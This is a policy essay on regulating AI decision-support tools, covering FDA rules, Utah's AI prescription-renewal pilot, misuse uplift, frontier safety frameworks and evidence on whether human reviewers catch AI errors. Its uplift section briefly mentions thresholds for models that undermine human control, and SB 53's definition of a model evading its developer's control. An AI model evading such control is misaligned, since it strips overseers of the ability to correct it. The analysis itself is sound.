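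Each row of the table below changes one thing. The first two rows are the FDA's own examples of software it would regulate, though it doesn't name the tests they fail. The other rows apply the FDA's guidance to cases it doesn't discuss.

| Change to the program | Likely problem | Does its autonomy change? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours | Review: the doctor may have no time to check | No |
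| Adds genetic variants with no established relevance | Inputs and information | No |
| Reads the raw heart trace | Inputs | No |
| Hides which factors raised the score | Review | No |
| Shows the score to the patient instead of a doctor | Recommendation: the user isn't a professional | No |
| Orders medication when the score is high | Recommendation: it replaces the doctor's judgement | Yes |

Only the last change makes the program more autonomous. The other versions still produce a number for a person to consider, yet each would lose the exemption. "Decision support" is a much broader category than the one Congress exempted. A lawmaker who wanted to apply the American approach to hiring, for example, would have to write equivalents of all these conditions, and a CV ranker that doesn't explain its scores would probably fail to meet them.

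### Grading medical AI by autonomy

Other proposals do grade medical AI by how much it does without a clinician. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak (2020), in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence*, adapted the driving levels to medicine. They illustrated their five levels with software for mammograms:

- Level 1: it highlights suspicious areas of the image.
- Level 2: it gives a risk score, which a clinician interprets.
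- Level 3: it recommends whether to do a biopsy, with a clinician available as backup.
- Level 4: it makes the recommendation with no clinician on standby.
- Level 5: it does the same for any population and in any health system.

One proposal would hold the clinician liable at the two lowest levels and the developer at the two highest. At level 3, liability would depend on the case. Interface's proposal for AI agents is similar.

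Under the Cures Act, even the level 1 program is a device, because it analyses an image. Bitterman and colleagues' levels describe how much responsibility the clinician keeps, while the Act's inputs test leaves long-regulated kinds of software under FDA oversight whatever the clinician does.

Since 2022, the American Medical Association's code book, which doctors and insurers use to describe medical services for billing, has sorted AI services into three classes. An assistive service detects relevant data without analysing it. An augmentative service analyses or measures data in a clinically meaningful way. In both cases, a doctor must interpret the result. An autonomous service interprets data and reaches conclusions without a doctor's involvement at the time. Software that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage can do this.

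The AMA further divides autonomous services by what a doctor must do afterwards. At the lowest level, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, but nothing happens unless a doctor acts. At the middle level, the software starts the process and alerts a doctor, who can override it. At the highest level, treatment goes ahead unless a doctor contests it.

A service that the AMA classes at the lowest level of "autonomous" can still be decision support, because a person makes the treatment decision. The label makes sense for billing, which depends on how much work the doctor did, but it would cause confusion in a safety law. A service's class also doesn't measure how much harm a wrong answer could do.

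The FDA is considering a grading that would include both. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. One axis is how independently a function acts, from giving information, through directing the user towards an action, to acting under supervision and then alone. The other is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. (An older international framework for medical software also uses two dimensions.)

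Innolitics lists some of the paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high-risk, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is rated less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. The agency would also look at whole conversations, since a chatbot may begin with general facts and end by telling the user what to do.

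Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk, because patients may be less able to tell whether an answer is reliable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to presuming that they do. It argues that a tool that gives a patient questions for the next appointment is very different from one that recommends changing a dose immediately. The Chamber supports the two axes in principle but warns that sharp category lines would lead companies to design around the lines instead of the risk. The examples of Tesla and Uber lend that warning some support.

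None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a basis for discussion that proposes no changes. RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper leaves open which generative AI tools count as devices and how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

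### Utah's prescription renewals

In a pilot with the start-up Doctronic, Utah is testing a medical AI that acts rather than only advises. Patients with chronic conditions ask it to renew an existing prescription from a clinician, and it checks their prescription history and asks them medical questions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the pilot covers 190 common medications and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections.

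The system becomes more autonomous in stages. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication. After that, the system can send renewals in that class straight to the pharmacy and passes only uncertain cases to a doctor. A renewal costs the patient $4.

State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. So a system designed to act alone went ahead under a state waiver, while a heart-risk score would need FDA authorisation merely because its reasoning is hidden. Autonomy evidently didn't determine how strictly regulators treated the two.

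Doctors objected early. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said that leaving physicians out poses serious risks. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned about only after the agreement was in place. The board argued that a renewal requires a new clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. The state's AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation in the first phase.

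TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported the first five months of results. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time and wanted more information, such as a lab result, in the other 9%. When it passed a case on, the doctor thought this was too cautious 31% of the time.

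For every 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals, and a doctor would want more information before approving about 65 of them. Without a reviewing doctor, those 65 patients would receive their medicine anyway. They wouldn't necessarily be harmed, since many of the missing lab results would turn out normal. The doctors relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could also have missed problems it didn't ask about.

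Doctronic had earlier told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That figure came from the company's own review of a different task, so the pilot's results are better evidence about renewals.

A threshold of 250 reviews is enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. Suppose the system makes a dangerous error in one renewal out of 1,000. The chance that 250 reviews contain no such error is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%, so the system would probably pass. Utah could reduce this risk by having doctors keep checking a random sample of renewals after the threshold.

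The pilot also raises the question of who is responsible for the result. When a doctor signs a renewal, the doctor is. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician, but Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability if the AI's errors injure patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system first received.

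### When the user means harm

The argument so far assumes that the user wants a good result. A licensed doctor usually does, and one who doesn't can lose their licence. But anyone can open an account with a general chatbot, and a few of its users will want to hurt people.

Like the would-be poisoner mentioned earlier, those users make the decisions themselves, and that protects nobody. Their ability to judge advice makes them more dangerous. A high catch rate in a hospital protects patients from the software's mistakes, but it lets a would-be attacker discard the chatbot's bad suggestions and use the good ones. Someone planning mass murder also may not expect to be held accountable, or may not care.

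The appropriate measure here is uplift, which can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success without the system)

The success rate without the system has to account for everything else the person could use, such as textbooks and search engines. A chatbot that repeats a well-known encyclopedia article provides almost no uplift, even if the subject is alarming. A small uplift can still matter. If one attack in 1,000 would succeed without the system and three in 1,000 with it, uplift is only 0.2 percentage points, but three times as many attacks succeed.

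Leading AI companies assess this kind of danger separately from autonomy in their frontier safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would make a model too risky to release without stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a category for biological and chemical threats. A model reaches the "High" level in that category if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, even if it takes no action itself. The framework treats AI self-improvement as a separate category and lists long-range autonomy among risks for further research. Google DeepMind likewise separates thresholds for misuse by people from those for models that might undermine human control.

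A model would reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for biology if it helped experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. A framework that covered only the second ability could miss a model whose advice is very dangerous.

Companies measure uplift partly by comparing how well people do tasks with and without a model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had small groups write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out serious uplift and released the model under stricter safeguards.

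But someone who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core set, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial is good evidence that practical skill was still a major obstacle for beginners using mid-2025 models. It is much less reassuring about today's models, which are far more capable, or about users who already have laboratory training.

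Dangerous uplift calls for different duties from those for autonomous systems. A rule requiring a person to approve every step would not stop an attacker, who would approve them all. Developers can instead train a model to refuse, monitor conversations for signs of misuse, verify who gets access to sensitive abilities and protect the model from theft. Some of these measures deliberately reduce the user's control. They also hinder honest users, such as a vaccine researcher whose question resembles an attacker's.

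A lawmaker can accept all this and still exempt the heart-risk score, because it would be of almost no help to someone planning a murder. The argument for lighter rules is strongest when the tool is narrow or its users are accountable professionals, and weakest for a general model that will advise anyone on almost anything.

### How California defines catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers both dangerous advice and dangerous autonomy. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, as the law defines it.

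The law defines that risk as a foreseeable and material one that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
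- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot with no tools can meet the weapons condition, even though a person directs everything it does. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, which works as a rough test of uplift. The test is rough because a model can be very useful without revealing secrets, for example by combining scattered public facts or explaining why someone's attempt failed. A developer could argue that each fact was already public, and a regulator could reply that no public source had put them together in a similar form.

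SB 53 treats cyberattacks differently. Suppose a criminal uses a model's advice to shut down a hospital network but reviews and directs every step, and the model stays under the criminal's control. The criminal is breaking other laws, but the attack falls outside SB 53's definition, however many patients die, because it has meaningful human supervision and involves no weapon on the list. The same attack would meet the definition if an agent carried it out alone.

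## Whether people catch the errors in the advice they are given

The argument for lighter rules on decision support depends on people rejecting advice that is wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong advice they reject. If a tool gives bad advice in 50 cases out of 1,000 and its user rejects it in 30 of them, the catch rate is 60% and 20 errors get through.

A reviewer can also reject good advice. Let a be the share of cases in which the system is right, c the catch rate, and o the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The share of final decisions that are right is then:

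a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Review makes the system more accurate only if it removes more errors, (1 − a)c, than it adds, a × o. The tool in the example is right 95% of the time, and a user who overrules more than about 3% of its correct advice makes the system less accurate.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes people less likely to catch an error even when the error is a missing warning. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small and used an unusually large number of AI errors, but it shows that a tool can do harm by failing to flag a problem.

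### Why people defer

Checking advice often takes more time than it is worth to the user. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes over-reliance as often a rational trade-off between costs and benefits. Suppose a tool is right 98 times out of 100 and a doctor needs ten minutes to check each answer. Even if she never missed an error, she would need over eight hours on average to find each one, and a busy doctor won't keep that up for long.

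Long runs of correct advice make checking seem even less worthwhile. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused the dangerous command less often after they had answered many other requests.

People also defer more when they can't easily verify the advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A doctor can compare a suggested dose with a published table in seconds, but she may have to work through the whole case again to check a suggested diagnosis.

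Fear of blame can also lead doctors to accept wrong advice. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if she rejects a right one. If she expects a court or an employer to judge the second mistake more harshly, agreeing with the software is safer for her even when she has doubts. *Trust or Verify*, the protocol for a trial of doctors using ChatGPT, lists other likely causes, including long shifts and a diffusion of responsibility.

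Wrong advice from an AI can mislead people even if they don't trust computers more than human experts. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Doctors who received wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of the ChatGPT trial, which tested how planted errors affected 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three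 of the cases.

The doctors given the altered advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, while the others did so in 90.5%.

These averages understate the effect of the bad advice, because half of the cases had no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the misled group still diagnosed about 62% of the altered cases correctly. But some of those doctors may never have seen the bad advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

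Radiologists did worse in an older experiment that Sánchez reviews. The researchers gave 27 of them mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many such studies, also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

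Real catch rates could be higher or lower than these. The radiologists had no patients at risk, which may have made them careless. But a real system would be wrong much less than 30% of the time, so radiologists would have less reason to be suspicious of it.

An experiment with a much simpler task makes it less likely that low scores on cases with wrong advice were due to the difficulty of those cases. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells. People working alone misclassified only 4% of the samples on which the simulated AI was wrong. People who saw its advice misclassified between 32% and 35% of them, so the advice caused most of their mistakes.

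Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real consultations, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes and found none. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but little evidence of how often doctors catch the chatbot's errors.

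### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Most employers that use AI to screen applicants say a person reviews the results. In a 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The researchers tested whether reviewers would correct a racially biased AI.

Their 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers discard answers from people who weren't paying attention.

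Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they saw no AI recommendations or ones that favoured neither group. Wilson and colleagues showed some participants recommendations with a moderate racial preference, based on the behaviour of real language models, and these participants' choices didn't differ significantly from the AI's. When the AI recommended candidates of only one race for a high-status job, participants favoured that race about 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

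Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless those biases were obvious. But even when the AI was completely one-sided, participants departed from its recommendations only about 9% to 15% of the time.

The participants weren't professional recruiters, although those with hiring experience did no better. A more important limitation is that the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so a reviewer who accepted the AI's choices made no clear mistake on any single shortlist. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many shortlists, which a recruiter using the CV ranker from the earlier examples would have little reason to do.

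The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. To give them a reason to choose carefully, their pay depended on how well a chosen job applicant had done at adding numbers or how much money a chosen loan applicant had returned.

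About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both kinds equally. Those without AI slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

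But they often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion may be the more common problem, since a systematic review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people more often rely on AI too little than too much.

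Regulators should therefore be careful about treating override rates as evidence that people catch an AI's errors. These professionals often overruled the AI, but its discrimination still affected their decisions because they didn't overrule it in the right cases. An employer could truthfully report that its recruiters reject nearly half of the software's recommendations, but that wouldn't show that they correct any of its errors.

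### When the system is better than its supervisor

The broadest evidence on people working with AI is a few years old. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences in standard deviations, so that they could compare experiments with different scoring systems. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. However, they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which one that was:

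| Better alone | Combination compared with the better one |
|---|---|
| The person | 0.46 better |
| The AI | 0.54 worse |

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks that illustrate the pattern. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, better than either achieved alone. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept everything it said. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

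Supporters of decision support can reasonably cite the first result, because it means these tools usually help their users. But exempting the tools from safety rules relies on those users to protect others from the tools' mistakes. When the AI was better alone, its supervisors made the results worse on average, adding more errors than they removed.

The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions, but they also gave a wrong rating in 17.7% of the cases where the suggestion was right. At those rates, their review would improve the results of a system that was right less than about 72% of the time and worsen the results of a more accurate one. The 72% is only an illustration, because people would probably overrule a more accurate system less often, which would change the rates.

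Language models have probably made this problem more common, because they outperform their users on more tasks. In the chatbot study that Gottlieb cited, 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes a "dominance trap" in clinical data, where an AI's large advantage over people discourages them from correcting it.

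They also show mathematically that a person and an AI working together can outperform each alone only if each corrects enough of the other's errors. This can happen even when people have automation bias, as long as the person and the AI tend to make mistakes in different cases. A weak reviewer may therefore still be useful if she has information the software lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule the formula, however good it usually is.

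The results don't show that a better system should work unsupervised, because averages of this kind usually count all errors equally. A reviewer who adds ten trivial errors but prevents one death does more good than harm. The results do mean that lawmakers can't assume a person makes a good system safer, so someone has to measure whether that is true.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

A reviewer who catches errors today may become worse at it after years of relying on the software. A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland is the best-known evidence. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work.

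*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study of 19 endoscopists at four centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

If the AI caused that drop, it did so remarkably fast. But the researchers didn't randomly assign which endoscopists got used to AI, and other things changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may explain the drop. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient, which matters more for cancer, stayed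 about the same.

A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

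The Norwegian trial had more data and followed the same doctors for longer, so it should count for more, but it doesn't rule out the Polish result. The AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, who found polyps in 26.7% of patients while using it, so they had little reason to depend on it. The seven less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and didn't end up worse than they had started. Loss of skill is a plausible risk of decision support, but nobody has yet established how common it is.

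### Designs that raise the catch rate

Some of these failures come from the way the software presents its advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation seemed. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

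The researchers set the colour of the light by averaging ratings from three other language models. These models therefore helped find the errors, and the doctors did better because they knew where to look. This seems a promising way to use a doctor's limited time. But if all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green, and the doctor will have even less reason to check.

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that this can reduce over-reliance. But answering first takes longer, which removes much of the reason for buying the tool.

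Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference overall, and neither did telling people how confident the AI was. Explanations that contrast the AI's answer with an alternative can make people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to follow good advice. The FDA's review test depends on showing doctors the basis for a recommendation, so the evidence for it is weaker than common sense suggests. An explanation might still help if it gives the doctor something to check, such as a link to the study behind a suggested drug.

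Simple warnings may help a little. In the experiment with dark and light cells, participants who were told the AI might make errors at first did about as badly as the rest, but later they misclassified 15% of the relevant samples, compared with 24% for the rest.

Vaccaro and colleagues would prefer to divide the work, giving the AI only the parts it clearly does better than people. Only three of the 106 experiments they reviewed had tried this, with encouraging but inconclusive results.

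Because designs and tasks differ so much, some researchers want proof that human oversight works for each system. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU AI Act, argued that the law should rely on human overseers only where they have proved effective. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* makes a similar case. It describes child-welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice as an example of how oversight sometimes works. But it also describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

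### What legal scholars conclude

Ben Green reached a similar conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they generally asked people to do things that research shows they can't do reliably. He thought such policies were worse than useless, because the promise of oversight makes governments and the public more comfortable with flawed software. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public could then review that justification.

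Green was writing about governments, but his proposal would also change the debate over decision-support tools. A provider that wanted lighter rules because a person reviews its tool's advice would have to report how often reviewers catch the tool's errors. Testing this would cost money, which is a drawback for small companies, although the trials above needed only a few dozen doctors each.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers add a person to an automated process for many different reasons and often don't say which. Correcting mistakes is only one of them. The person may also be there to slow things down, explain a decision, treat the people affected with dignity or take responsibility. Each job needs different skills and powers. A recruiter who phones rejected applicants and listens to them may do something valuable even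 if she never changes a decision, but that value doesn't justify lighter safety rules.

Crootof and colleagues also warn that a person and a machine can combine their weaknesses as easily as their strengths, for example when a tired reviewer works with software that fails in unusual cases. They therefore want the law to regulate the two as one system.

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when such a system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, despite having had little control over the failure. The operator shields the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew suddenly had to fly manually with unreliable speed readings. Public accounts focused on the pilots'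 errors and paid less attention to the automation that had left them unprepared.

The Uber crash in Arizona fits her description fairly well. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and deserved some blame, but Uber had designed a job that required someone to spend hours watching a machine that usually worked.

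This weakens another premise of the argument for leniency, that the user is accountable for the result. The threat of blame can make a doctor more careful if she has the time and information to check the advice. If she doesn't, holding her responsible protects the software's maker but doesn't help the patient.

### Which tasks support the premise

The premise that people can judge advice holds up best when the tool marks something the user can check at a glance. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, described by Sánchez, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and required 44% fewer readings. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 colonoscopy trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. A doctor can look at a marked spot and dismiss it in seconds. But this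 protects patients only from false alarms, not from missed cancers like those the British readers overlooked when the AI hadn't marked them.

The premise is weaker for open-ended diagnosis, where checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. Doctors catch many of the errors, as the trial in Pakistan suggests, but not enough for a regulator to ignore the software's accuracy.

People and AI may work together better on writing tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of the two did slightly better than the better of the two alone when the task was to create something, although this result could have been due to chance. A person who drafts a letter with an AI can rewrite the bad sentences and keep the good ones, whereas a person who receives a yes-or-no recommendation can only accept or reject it.

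People mostly fail to catch errors that appear only across many cases, such as bias in hiring. Hundreds of American hospitals, for example, adopted a program for predicting sepsis before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked its performance on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could see that many alerts were wrong, but they could not tell from treating their own patients how many cases the program had missed.

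## Legal tests for whether a human really decides

Several laws apply only when a machine plays a large enough part in a decision about someone, but they set very different thresholds. The table below orders them by how many decisions their wording covers, from fewest to most.

| Law | Operative words | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | May 2018 |
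| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement" | 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | In force January 2026, with these duties starting 1 January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | "materially influence" a consequential decision | 1 January 2027 |

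### From "solely" to "materially influence"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The regulation's preamble, which the EU Court of Justice reproduces in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting "without any human intervention" as examples of decisions covered by Article 22. If "solely" is taken literally, a company could avoid Article 22 by having a clerk glance at each result.

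The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* kept the word "solely" and defined a solely automated decision as one taken with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance about the new rules until 29 May 2026.

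The Act also relaxed the duties. The ICO describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. An employer can now let software reject applicants without relying on one of the old exceptions. But the employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a person to intervene. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

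A narrower test applies to the UK's intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision therefore falls outside the test if an officer had that opportunity, even if the officer never used it. An employer would find it much harder to argue that an unused opportunity was meaningful involvement.

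California's regulations cover technology that "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which is narrower than it sounds. They define the phrase as using a system's output to make a decision "without human involvement", as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. To count as human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

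An earlier draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a key factor. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), objected that the agency was turning a limited privacy law into broad AI regulation. It wanted people to have a right to opt out only of decisions made without human involvement. According to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*, technology companies, civil society groups and Governor Gavin Newsom lobbied the agency before its board approved the final version 5–0. The CPPA also removed references to AI from the text, explaining that the rules protect privacy whatever technology a business uses.

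New York City's law covers hiring and promotion. The phrase "substantially assist" could include almost any useful software, but the final rule printed with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* limits it to three situations. An employer is covered if it:

- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

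A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

Colorado has the broadest test. The state replaced its 2024 law on "high-risk" AI in May, and a legal challenge by x.AI could delay the new one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a system "materially influences" a decision if its output is a more than trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, including by ranking or scoring people. The law covers decisions about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. It excludes clerical uses and tools that only summarise or organise information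 for a person to review.

Colorado's duties are fairly light. A company must give notice that it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. That person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision.

### The four hiring products under each test

The table below applies these tests to the four hiring products from the earlier examples. The answers are this author's reading of the texts.

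| Product | EU, UK and California | New York City | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV formatter | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| CV ranker | Depends on how the recruiter reviews the files | Depends on how much weight the ranking has | Covered |
| Pre-screener | Covered for the applicants it rejects | Covered | Covered |
| Automated recruiter | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The tests give the same results for the formatter and the automated recruiter but differ most for the ranker. Suppose a trained recruiter reads all 400 applications, gives the ranking a little weight and often departs from it. The EU, UK and California tests probably don't cover her decisions, and neither does New York's. Colorado's does, because the ranking still affects who gets an interview.

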